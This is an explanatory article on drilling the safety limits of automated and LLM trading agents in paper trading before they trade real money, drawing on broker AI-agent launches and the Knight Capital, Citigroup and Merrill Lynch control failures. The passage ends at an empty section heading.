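# Testing safety limits in paper trading before giving automated and AI trading systems live authority

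## Paper trading, safety limits and live authority

Paper trading is trading with simulated money and simulated fills (order executions) against live market prices. Traders use it mainly to try out a strategy without risking money. They can also use it to test whether the safety limits on an automated trading system work before the system receives live authority, which is permission to send orders that commit real money. An automated system can send a great many orders before a person notices a problem, so its operator usually sets limits on it, such as a maximum order size, a loss at which trading stops, or a way to revoke its access. These limits may go unused for months, and a profitable paper record does not show that they will work when needed.

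### The order path

Every order follows a series of steps called the order path. The trading system produces the order, risk checks accept or reject it, and a broker sends accepted orders to an exchange, where they may find a counterparty. If an order is filled, confirmation returns along the same path and the trading system updates its record of what it owns. Limits can be applied at any step. For example, a programmer can write an order cap into the trading system, run it as a separate risk check, or have the broker enforce it. The choice matters because a fault in the trading system can disable the limits written into it.

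*Trading with your agent*, published by the American retail broker Robinhood, lists ten tools that an AI agent can call. One fetches prices, one simulates an order and returns warnings, one places an order and one cancels it. Most of the others only look up information. Simulating an order and placing it are separate calls, so a warning from the simulation informs the agent but does not by itself block the order.

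How a trading system generates orders makes a large difference to testing. A rule-based program uses fixed conditions, such as "buy 100 shares when the price closes above its 50-day average". Given the same prices and starting state, it will normally send the same orders, so an engineer who sees a limit fail can repeat the test exactly. In an LLM trading agent, a large language model chooses the orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information (news and charts as well as prices), stores experiences in a memory, reasons about what to do, trades, and learns from the outcome. The agent's behaviour can therefore change between the test and the live account without anyone editing the code, because its memory has grown or the news is different.

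An LLM agent also accepts instructions in ordinary language, which are easy to mistake for limits. "Never lose more than 10%" in a prompt is only a request unless separate software measures the loss and blocks the orders. The consumer-finance site Finder recounts the case of Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading bot that an OpenAI employee built with $50,000 and the instruction to "make no mistakes". On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. Finder doubts that the usual consumer precautions would have helped, since the error took seconds and nobody could react in time. A cap on the size of a single transfer, enforced outside the model, can block an oversized transfer automatically.

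### Backtests, replays, test environments and paper trading

People often use "simulation" for four quite different arrangements, and each exercises a different stretch of the order path.

A backtest runs a strategy over past prices, with no live connection to a broker, and can cover years of trading in minutes. It can show that a loss rule would have fired on a certain date, but not whether a broker would have received the cancellation, because no order leaves the program. The research literature relies on backtests and similar exercises, often reported with little detail. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues treat as their core evidence, 47 had explicit transaction costs, and 47 had an account of how orders turn into fills. Each is missing for roughly two in five systems, so a reader cannot tell how closely their simulated trading resembled real trading.

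A replay also uses past data, but feeds it message by message, in the original order, through the software that will trade live. An engineer can replay a volatile day to check whether the system detects interruptions in the price feed. The recorded market cannot respond to the system's orders, so a replay cannot show how much the system's selling would have moved the price.

Many brokers and exchanges run a test environment, a separate copy of their order-handling system that accepts orders in the normal message format but never executes them in the real market. An operator can use it to check that the broker rejects an oversized order, or that a login stops working once someone disables it. Prices there may be artificial, so it is poorly suited to observing how losses build up. The test login also usually differs from the one the live system will use.

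Paper trading uses live prices in real time, so the system encounters data faults and news that nobody selected in advance. Software estimates the fills, and its assumptions can be more favorable than live trading. A paper test of the safety limits may cover most of the order path or only its first step, depending on where the paper trading runs. If the broker hosts the paper account, orders go out through the broker's interface and replies come back. If paper mode is a setting inside the trading program, orders may never leave the machine.

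### Three kinds of limit

A stop condition is a rule that blocks orders or halts trading when a specified event occurs. The event might be a stale price, too many orders in a minute, or a mismatch between the positions the system has recorded and those the broker reports.

A drawdown trigger is a stop condition that acts on losses. Drawdown is the fall in account value from its highest point so far, as a percentage of that point:

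drawdown = (highest value so far − current value) ÷ highest value so far × 100%

Suppose an account rises from $10,000 to $12,000 and then falls to $10,800. The drawdown is (12,000 − 10,800) ÷ 12,000, or 10%, although the account is still $800 in profit. A 10% drawdown limit would trigger at this point, but a 10% limit measured from the opening deposit would not trigger until the account fell to $9,000.

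The 10% drawdown calculation depends on the account's peak value, which the program has to store. If the program keeps the peak only in working memory and restarts when the account stands at $10,800, the peak resets to $10,800 and the trigger falls to $9,720. A withdrawal causes the opposite error. Unless the program corrects for it, taking out $1,200 at the $12,000 peak looks like a 10% drawdown, even though no money was lost. A paper account can expose both faults if somebody deliberately restarts the program and simulates a withdrawal. Such a test, which makes a limit fire on purpose and checks what follows, is called a drill.

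The revocation path is the series of steps a person or another system takes to withdraw live authority. These may include pressing a pause button in an app, disabling a login, or calling the broker's support desk. Unlike a stop condition, which takes effect when a specified event occurs, revocation requires a person or monitoring program to decide that trading should end and then complete every step.

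When one of these limits triggers, the system can either halt, which stops new orders but leaves existing positions open, or flatten, which closes all open positions. Operators do not always choose between the two deliberately. Suppose the account in the example consists entirely of shares when the limit triggers at $10,800. If the system halts and the shares fall another 5%, the account drops to $10,260 and the drawdown reaches 14.5%, even though the limit worked as designed. Flattening ends that exposure, but it requires the system to send more orders just when something has gone wrong and to accept whatever price buyers offer. The difference between the expected price and the price obtained, called slippage, can carry the final loss well past the trigger level. A halt that rejects every order will also block the sales needed to flatten.

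Neither takes effect instantly, because some orders may already have reached the broker or the exchange. The time to stop runs from the event that should stop trading until the last order is cancelled or filled. For a fast system, this may be the most informative measurement from a drill, since a limit that triggers correctly but takes four minutes to stop trading gives less protection than one that takes a second.

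### AI trading agents reach retail customers

Until 2026, these matters mainly concerned trading firms and hobbyist programmers. On 31 March that year, the retail broker Public began rolling out AI agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*; Robinhood followed on 27 May, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June. Webull also launched a connection for agents that year.

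Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July, The Information reported, and more than 150,000 by late September, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). That is only about half of one percent of its customers, but these were people willing to connect an outside agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other services. At the end of September, Robinhood put a simpler agent inside its app and opened it to all of its roughly 29 million customers. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) says users pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, type instructions in plain English, and can set up a "Loop" that keeps looking for trades overnight. Roberts also writes that agents transact on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. TradingPedia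 describes the same figure as tool queries, which is much more plausible because it works out to about 200 a day for each of 150,000 accounts, and fetching a price counts as a query.

Finder compared the disclosures behind the five firms' products:

| Product | Who bears a loss | Built-in limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | The customer assumes all risk | Dedicated, separately funded account; notification of each trade; disconnection at any time |
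| Public Agents | The customer alone judges whether a strategy is suitable and verifies the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it goes live |
| SoFi Composer | The customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | Customer sets the rules in advance and can backtest them |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility for the trading | Isolated sub-account; customer sets capital limits, permitted assets and trade-size caps |
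| Webull MCP Server | The customer alone verifies orders and monitors positions; Webull accepts no liability for AI-directed decisions | Direct connection to the main account; no separate sub-account described |

The middle column hardly varies. The usual investor insurance doesn't fill the gap either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers assets that go missing when a brokerage fails, up to $500,000 per customer, but Finder points out that it doesn't cover a bad trade inside a solvent account.

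The measures in the right-hand column vary a good deal, and only some of them work without the customer's attention. Coinbase's cap on trade size applies automatically, whereas the usefulness of a trade notification or an option to disconnect depends on the customer responding. Robinhood's agent can read all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in a dedicated one, so without borrowed money the most it can lose is what the customer put there. Roberts reports that the in-app version also limits how much the agent may trade at a time and lets the customer require confirmation before each order. SoFi's backtest is the only form of simulated trading in Finder's comparison.

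Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that an agent's strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Its *AI Agent Agreement* set the terms on which Robinhood employees tested a pre-release version of the in-app agent. These were not customer terms, and Robinhood may have changed the product since. Employees could set up automations that ran as often as once a minute and, with approvals switched off, kept trading until the employee paused or deleted them. Pausing was an incomplete halt, in the sense used above, because it prevented new instructions but did not affect orders Robinhood had already received.

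Under the same agreement, Robinhood staff tested the agent by trading with their own money. Robinhood warned them, "This is not a simulation or paper-trading environment", and said that the setting that makes the agent ask for approval was still under construction and might not work. The testers therefore had live authority while one of the main limits was unfinished. It is unclear from the agreement whether Robinhood had separately tried that setting in simulation.

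Regulators have noticed these products but have not so far addressed whether brokers must show that safety limits work. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA, which supervises American brokerages, named agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's intent as a risk in its 2026 report, and advised firms to build in safeguards and track what agents do. In a letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee put 13 questions to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They asked, among other things, whether the SEC had required or recommended trade approval or limits on funding, positions or order size, who is liable when an agent errs, and whether agents with similar training could all sell at once. They did not ask whether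 a broker must show that a limit works.

The members wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, found no public response by 13 August. Finder knew of none either, and the SEC appears to have published no reply since. The nearest thing to an SEC position came before the letter, at a Senate hearing in February. FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* reports that Atkins shared a senator's worries about autonomous agents at brokerages but said that "people are still experimenting" and that it was probably too early to tell.

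That leaves operators, brokers and customers to decide what counts as adequate proof, and there are three broad views. The first is that the operator should deliberately trigger every limit in paper trading before the system trades real money. The second is that simulation leaves out too much of what goes wrong, so only small live exposure deserves trust. That exposure would then expand through staged deployment, in which live authority grows in steps, each with its own caps and conditions for moving up or down. The third is that where a limit is placed matters more than how it is rehearsed, and that limits belong where the trading system cannot access them.

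## Why a limit that has never fired gives false assurance

A year without hitting a limit doesn't show that a trading system's limit works, though its operator may take it as a good sign. The record would look much the same if the limit had broken in March and nothing had happened since that should have triggered it. Engineers call this a dormant failure, meaning a fault in a safety control that stays hidden until somebody needs the control. Faults in the rest of a trading program tend to show up within days, because the program fetches prices and sends orders all the time. But the code behind a limit may run every day without ever reaching the line that blocks an order.

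A limit shown on a settings page can still fail to stop an order in several ways. The table below gives an example of each for a $10,000 account, with a drill that would expose it.

| What is wrong with the limit | Example | Drill that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no connection to the order path | A dashboard turns red at a 10% drawdown, but the program that sends orders never reads the dashboard | Push the paper account past 10%, then try to place an order |
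| Nobody armed it | The operator typed in a stop-loss level and left the switch beside it off | Move a simulated price through the level and look for the sale |
| It is too wide | The order cap is $1 million | Submit the smallest order that would do unacceptable harm, perhaps $5,000 |
| It uses the wrong units | The operator meant a cap of 500 dollars, and the program reads 500 shares | Submit a 100-share order at $50 a share |
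| It warns and does not block | A simulated order returns a warning, and the agent places the real order anyway | Ignore the warning and see whether the order reaches the broker |
| It is easy to override | One click dismisses every warning at once | Have someone who doesn't know about the drill enter the faulty order |
| It depends on the part that fails | The drawdown calculation uses a price feed that has frozen | Cut the feed and see whether trading stops |

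A cap that is too high may be the hardest of these to find, because it passes the obvious test. If the cap is set at $1,000,000 and the operator submits an order for $1,000,001, the software rejects it as configured, and the operator records a pass.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2012. It lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unwanted trading one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, traces the loss to code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

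The code, called Power Peg, sat in Knight's order router, which split each customer order into smaller orders and sent those to exchanges. Power Peg originally had its own stop condition. A counter added up the shares already traded, and the router stopped sending smaller orders once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on, but nothing did for seven years.

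In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once activated the old function. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The same flag then started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The staged installation probably gave the fault no chance to appear earlier, because the exchange's program did not start until 1 August.

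From about 8:01 that morning, orders for early trading caused an internal system at Knight to send automatic emails citing the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

At 9:30 the eighth server began processing 212 of the morning's retail orders. In trying to fill them, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's announcement (2013), or about 1,500 a second. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

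Several limits and checks might have stopped this, and each fell short for a different reason:

- The unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but no automated control used that limit to block orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Together that is more than 3,000 times the limit.
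- Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, so a viewer had to know them already, and it raised no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when volume was heavy, and its figures became inaccurate.
- A price control stopped orders from going out at prices more than 9.5% away from the market. It did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the open for the opening auction, and all 212 were of that type.

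The technology staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders began activating it there too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so the staff had to work out how to revoke the router's access while the position grew by billions.

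A drill on the 33 Account would have caught this. If someone had pushed a simulated position past $2 million and watched the router, they would have seen the orders keep flowing, without needing to know that Power Peg existed. Running the new code in a simulator would probably not have caught it, because the new code worked and the fault was in what one live server still contained. The best reason to test limits separately from the software they restrain seems to be that an operator can list the limits that are supposed to stop runaway trading, but nobody can list every fault that might cause it.

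Knight did review its controls in 2011, but according to the SEC, the assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not block an order. A firm can therefore test all its existing limits without noticing that one is missing. Knight was familiar with automatic shutdowns, since one of its trading groups had strategies that stopped when losses passed a set level.

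### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Several limits worked at Citigroup's London broker, but $1.4 billion of mistaken sales still went through. In May 2024 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of £61.6 million over its trading controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order minute by minute.

A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

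The trader checked the size before going on. A field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, using the previous day's index price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable that morning, so the software substituted a price of −1. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. At a price of −1, the field repeated whatever number the trader had typed, with a minus sign, so this check could not have caught any mix-up between value and units.

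A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. A trader could override the soft limits, which produced most of the warnings, but not the hard limits. The pop-up had one button to override all the soft warnings and another to cancel everything, and the trader chose the override. One of the soft limits applied to any basket above $100 million. It fired, but the missing data had affected it too, so its message gave no amount and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this message.

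The hard limits rejected 58 of the 349 orders in the basket, and those 58 were worth $248 billion. The trader clicked OK on a last box showing the remaining total of about $196 billion. Citigroup's algorithmic trading system refused another $7 billion and began to sell the rest in small slices meant to last all day. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion during the selling. That left 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, which no control had stopped when the trader noticed an unexpected position and, after several attempts, cancelled everything. The controls had held back about 94% of the error, but the remainder was still more than 400 times the intended trade, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

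Stopping the orders took nearly 14 minutes. The desk that usually watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alarms. That team emailed 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

One control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved a set percentage. Staff had loosened it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The change was probably sensible at the time, but staff set no date for reversing it. London also lacked a hard limit on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since May 2013. The FCA concludes that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

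Citigroup gave London that limit eleven days after the incident and set it at $4 billion. This is far below $444 billion but almost 70 times the trade the trader had meant to make. An error that turned $58 million into $3 billion would pass this limit, so other controls would have to catch it. One of them is the hard limit on each stock order, which Citigroup cut from $2 billion to $250 million.

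The PRA found that Citigroup tested its algorithms one system at a time and never tested the flow of an order across several systems. Each system could pass its own test while the connections between them went untested. A retail operator can make the same mistake by testing the loss calculation in one program and the broker connection in another, without checking that a loss in the first stops an order in the second.

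### Merrill Lynch and limits too high to matter

Merrill Lynch's limits were active on the order path and traders could not override them, but they were enormous. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of trading. Some other strategies had limits of up to 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

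Merrill's orders disrupted the market on at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014, and the firm paid a $12.5 million penalty. In one case, according to the securities enforcement blog SEC Actions' summary, *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell more than 99% in under two seconds. An order of that size is about one-thirteenth of a 5-million-share limit, so it would not trigger one. In another case, a customer asked for an order of 200,000 Tyco shares to be spread over the day, but a trader sent them all to the market at once. Only the speed was wrong, so any size limit that allowed the order the customer wanted would also have allowed the error.

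Merrill reviewed its controls periodically, as the market access rule requires of brokers with direct access to exchanges. SEC Actions reports that in these reviews Merrill confirmed that the controls were working as expected but never considered whether such high thresholds were effective. The exchanges also found that Merrill had set no capital threshold for two trading desks by the rule's deadline in November 2011, according to findings published by ICE, the parent of the New York Stock Exchange.

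In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the part of the business where the 2022 error later happened. According to the PRA, they judged all 19 to be operating effectively but four to be badly designed. A drill that checks only whether a limit fires at its stated level tests its operation but not its design. To judge the design, the operator has to work out the worst order the limit would let through and whether the account could survive it.

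Tightening every limit has drawbacks, however. A cap close to the size of ordinary orders will block some legitimate ones, and people who see warnings all day learn to click past them. Part of the problem with Citigroup's pop-up was that a soft limit on each stock produced hundreds of lines, and the one warning about the whole basket appeared among them. An operator could set a hard cap slightly above the largest order the strategy has reason to send, and review the cap whenever it blocks a legitimate order.

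### How long a broken limit stays broken

A simple calculation from the study of safety equipment shows what regular drills achieve. The failure rate in it is hypothetical.

Suppose a limit breaks at random at an average rate of r times a year. Someone drills it every T years, the drill finds any fault, and the operator repairs it immediately. If rT is small, the chance that the limit breaks between one drill and the next is about rT. A break is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the limit is out of action for half of it. The share of the time for which the limit is broken, its average unavailability, is therefore

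average unavailability ≈ rT × ½ = rT/2

With r = 0.2, or one failure every five years, a quarterly drill (T = 0.25) gives 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 2.5%. A yearly drill gives 10%, and a monthly one about 0.8%. The shortcut gives slightly high results for longer intervals; the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ rT, gives 9.4% for a yearly drill. Without drills, the chance that the limit is broken rises from 18% after one year to 63% after five.

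These figures are probably too kind, for a few reasons.

The formula holds only if the limit breaks independently of the emergency it is meant for. At Citigroup, the missing data feed corrupted the trader's own check and removed the amount from the basket warning when both mattered. If the event that causes the bad order also disables the limit, the limit is never available when needed, however often it is tested. Only a drill that reproduces the event, for instance by cutting the data feed before submitting the oversized order, would reveal the problem.

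Real failures also tend to follow software changes rather than arrive at a steady rate. In January 2021 Citigroup's business staff asked its technologists to switch off some checks in the order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against duplicate orders, a volume check and a price check. In May the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in one stock. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did, and by the time Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order, the router had generated 1,066,493 orders. The PRA explains that the firm's monitoring staff had seen nothing because the disabled control produced no notifications. It therefore looked the same on their screens as a working control with nothing to report.

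If the change took effect in the month the staff asked for it, a quarterly drill would have found the fault before May. A drill on the day of the change would have found it before it did any harm. Scheduled drills are still worthwhile because some changes, such as a broker updating its interface, happen without the operator's knowledge, but a change to anything on the order path is a better reason to run a drill than the date.

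Drills can also do damage. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Drills can also leave a limit switched off. If somebody forgets to re-arm the limit after one drill in fifty and nobody notices until the next drill, average unavailability rises by 2 percentage points, whether the drills are monthly or yearly. With monthly drills, this would cause more unavailability than the random failures, so each drill should end with a check that the limit is back at its live setting.

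### What thirty passes prove

Suppose that a limit has passed every drill so far. If its true chance of failing a drill is p, and the drills are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still reasonably compatible with the record is the one for which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

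95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

Thirty passes therefore leave an upper bound of almost 10% on the failure rate (9.5% without the approximation). The true rate may be lower, but thirty clean drills can't rule out one nearly that high. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 passes. A year of quarterly drills, which many operators would consider diligent, leaves it at 53%, calculated with the exact formula because the approximation doesn't work for so few tests.

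Repeating the same test makes this worse, because the calculation requires thirty independent drills. A program that compares an order with a cap will do the same thing every time if nothing else changes. Once it has rejected a 1,001-share order against a 1,000-share cap, submitting that order 29 more times adds very little, so the evidence is closer to n = 1 than to n = 30. For a single pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

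For the exact case tested, one pass on unchanged software may justify much more confidence than 3/n suggests. A patient who tolerates a drug today may react to it tomorrow, but a line of code that rejected 1,001 shares today will reject them tomorrow unless something changes, and an engineer can read the line to see why. This confidence does not extend to other cases. If someone had submitted a single $3 billion order to Citigroup's system every day for a year, the $2 billion limit on single orders would have rejected it every day, but none of those passes would have revealed that a basket had no hard limit on its total.

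*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical trials, states the same rule and adds that when a study reports no harm, researchers should ask how thorough its methods for detecting harm were. For a trading limit, thirty drills are most informative when they differ in the ways that real emergencies differ. An operator can vary the type and size of the order, or restart the program before the drill. The operator can also test the limit with many small orders instead of one large one, a frozen price, or a position that was already open when the program started. Even then, the 3/n bound applies only to situations like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover baskets if the operator never thought to include them.

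### Waiting for a drawdown trigger to fire

An operator might skip drills and run the system on paper for a few months, hoping that market moves will trigger the limits. For a drawdown limit, the operator can estimate how often this would work.

Take a strategy with no average gain or loss and an annual volatility of 15%, which is roughly that of a broad stock index in a calm year. Treat the account value as a Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of a continuous random walk, and for simplicity measure the drawdown as a percentage of the opening balance. The chance that it reaches a level a within a time T follows in a few steps:

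1. The drawdown is zero at every new peak and can never be negative.
2. By a result of the French mathematician Paul Lévy, the drawdown has the same probability distribution as the absolute value of a Brownian motion that starts at zero. So it reaches a exactly as often as a random walk from zero leaves the band between −a and +a.
3. A walk that touches +a is equally likely to finish above or below it. The chance of touching +a by time T is therefore twice the chance of finishing above it, or 2[1 − Φ(a/σ√T)], where σ is the annual volatility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
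4. The chance of touching −a is the same. Adding the two counts twice the few walks that touch both edges, which is negligible here, and gives

P(drawdown reaches a by time T) ≈ 4[1 − Φ(a/σ√T)]

For three months, σ√T is 15% × √0.25, or 7.5%. The formula gives a probability of about 36% for a 10% drawdown, which is 1.33 times σ√T, and about 1.5% for a 20% drawdown, which is 2.67 times σ√T. If drawdown is measured as a percentage of the peak, as defined earlier, the probabilities fall to roughly 32% and 0.6%.

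A three-month paper run would leave a 10% trigger untested about two times in three, and a 20% trigger untested almost every time. A longer run helps, but slowly. *Drawdowns of diffusions* (2024) gives a formula for the time until a drawdown first reaches a chosen level a. With annual volatility σ, it implies an average wait of (a/σ)² years, which is a little over five months for the 10% trigger and 21 months for the 20% trigger. The operator would have to wait about 53 years for the 20% trigger to fire thirty times and so reach the "almost 10%" bound.

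A profitable strategy takes longer still to trigger its drawdown limit, and the wait grows with its average return for a given volatility. *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (2014) gives (e^(γ*a*) − 1)/γ as the average height, above the opening balance, of the peak from which the account first falls by *a*. Here γ is twice the average annual return divided by the squared volatility. Subtracting *a* from that height gives the average gain when the limit triggers, and dividing that gain by the average annual return gives the average wait in years. If the strategy earns 15% a year with the same 15% volatility, the average wait for a 20% drawdown rises from 21 months to more than five years.

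Operators also use paper results to decide which systems get real money, and they will often revise or discard one that has just fallen 10%. Because of this selection effect, the systems that receive live authority are mostly those whose triggers never fired. A clean paper record would then be a reason to promote a strategy, but also a sign that nobody has yet seen its main loss limit work.

The operator can test the trigger fairly easily by setting it to 1% on the paper account. The same formula then gives an average wait of about one trading day, so the trigger should fire many times within a few weeks, whatever the market conditions. This is only a rough guide, because the model leaves out the overnight jumps in real prices. These firings would show whether the trigger can stop orders, but not whether 10% is the right level for the live account. Somebody would also have to remember to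 change the setting back.

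## The case for rehearsing every limit in paper trading

Supporters of rehearsal think an operator should force every limit to fire on a paper account before a system gets live authority. An operator can make a limit fire in several ways, such as lowering a drawdown trigger to 1%.

The best argument for rehearsing every limit on paper is that many of the faults that disable a limit occur whether or not the money is real. A program that reads a $500 cap as 500 shares, or loses its record of the account's peak when it restarts, will do the same on a paper account. The operator can find these faults there without losing money, and can trigger the same limit fifty times in an afternoon. Real losses are a poor substitute because each test of a 10% drawdown trigger costs a tenth of the account, and thirty in a row would turn $10,000 into $424. An operator could avoid this by feeding false losses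 to a live system, but then the real money would add risk without adding much to the test.

An operator also learns more from a failure on paper than from a pass. If an order cap lets an oversized order through to the paper broker, the same software will almost certainly let it through to the live one, so the system shouldn't trade real money. A system that passes may still have a problem, because something in the live account, such as a setting or a login, could differ.

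### Who recommends paper testing

Alpaca, an American broker, lets customers trade through their own programs. Its documentation, *Paper Trading*, lists events that a backtest may not show, including unfilled orders, price spikes and dropped connections, and advises customers to catch them in advance. Narain (2022) gives much the same advice in *From Back Test to Paper Trading*, on the website of another broker, Interactive Brokers. That broker's own guide, *Using a Paper Account*, encourages customers to test on paper before they move to live testing.

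Switching from paper to live trading takes a very small change at both brokers. Alpaca's paper and live accounts accept the same commands, and the customer changes only the login key and the web address. At Interactive Brokers, the change is one port number, from 7497 to 7496. This is a large part of the case for paper testing, since nearly all the software used in the drill will later trade live. It also means one wrong digit can send a drill's orders to the real market.

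Companies that build trading platforms give similar advice. Option Alpha's *Testing your bots* recommends a paper account before live capital and describes a button that tests one automation at a time. QuantConnect's *Paper Testing Agent* describes an AI agent that supervises the paper run. The agent checks whether the algorithm trades as its code specifies, then whether the trades match a backtest over the same dates, then whether the results stay within the range the backtest suggested. QuantConnect treats a paper drawdown of twice the worst drawdown in the backtest as a strong sign that the developer fitted the strategy too closely to past data. If the agent can't resolve a problem in three attempts, it stops the algorithm and reports to the user.

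datawookie's post *Setup an Alpaca Paper Trading Account* (2026) advises, "Test the plumbing before adding real money!" It also recommends matching the paper balance to the planned capital, because Alpaca's default of $100,000 can mislead someone who plans to deposit $1,000. The balance also affects whether a limit constrains trading. A $5,000 order cap can block orders on the default account, but it will never block an order that a customer with $1,000 can afford.

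Most of these documents recommend running the system on paper and watching it, which is a weaker test than triggering every limit. *Production Deployment*, the manual for the trading software library RustyBT, gives an example that runs a $100,000 paper account with a 10% drawdown breaker for two weeks. A strategy with 15% annual volatility and no average gain has well under a 1% chance of triggering the breaker in that time. *Paper Trading vs. Live Trading*, on Alpaca's website, warns that skipping paper trading risks real losses from technical flaws, but that staying in it too long can create a false sense of readiness.

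FIA, the futures industry's trade body, comes closer to the strict view. Its *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) says some tests should expose a system to events at least as severe as those expected in live trading. It also says developers should not release a system until it passes every test they consider necessary. FIA concedes that testing may miss faults, so it also wants risk controls and support staff.

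### How to run a drill

The same procedure works for most stop conditions and drawdown triggers:

1. **Write down the expected result.** The operator should record which orders the limit must block, which it must still allow, what happens to open positions, and the longest acceptable time to stop. Otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the system does. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) supplies some of the answers. Stale prices should raise an alert and block orders. A strategy that has repeated the same trade too many times should stay off until an authorized person turns it back on. If nobody has set an order-size limit for an instrument, the system should send no orders in it at all, which an operator can test by deleting the cap.

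2. **Force the condition, and confirm that it reached the system.** In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers introduced faults while LLM agents carried out tasks with software tools. Timeouts took effect in 99% of trials, but a missing tool did so in only 71%, because a fault in a tool has no effect until the agent calls it. The researchers dropped every trial in which the fault never occurred, which left 1,694 of 1,920. An operator who skips this check could record a pass for a drill in which nothing happened.

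3. **Time the response.** A program that checks the account once a minute may react in one second or in 59, so the operator should repeat the drill at different moments and record the longest time to stop.

4. **Check the broker's record as well as the system's log.** A faulty program can log a cancellation that the broker never received. FIA recommends comparing the system's records with a "drop copy", a separate report of orders and trades that comes from the exchange in close to real time. A retail customer can open the order history on the broker's website instead. This step needs a paper account that the broker hosts, since a simulator inside the trading software, such as the one that NautilusTrader's *Crate nautilus_sandbox* describes, leaves no outside record.

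5. **Restart the program while it is halted.** RustyBT's example saves its state every 60 seconds. If the program saves a halt only at those moments, a crash 20 seconds after the limit fires could erase it. The operator should therefore kill the program abruptly as well as close it normally.

6. **Confirm that the halt persists until a person resets it.** The operator restores normal data, waits, and tries to place an order. After the reset, ordinary orders should go through again, with the limit back at its live setting.

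### Ways to make a limit fire

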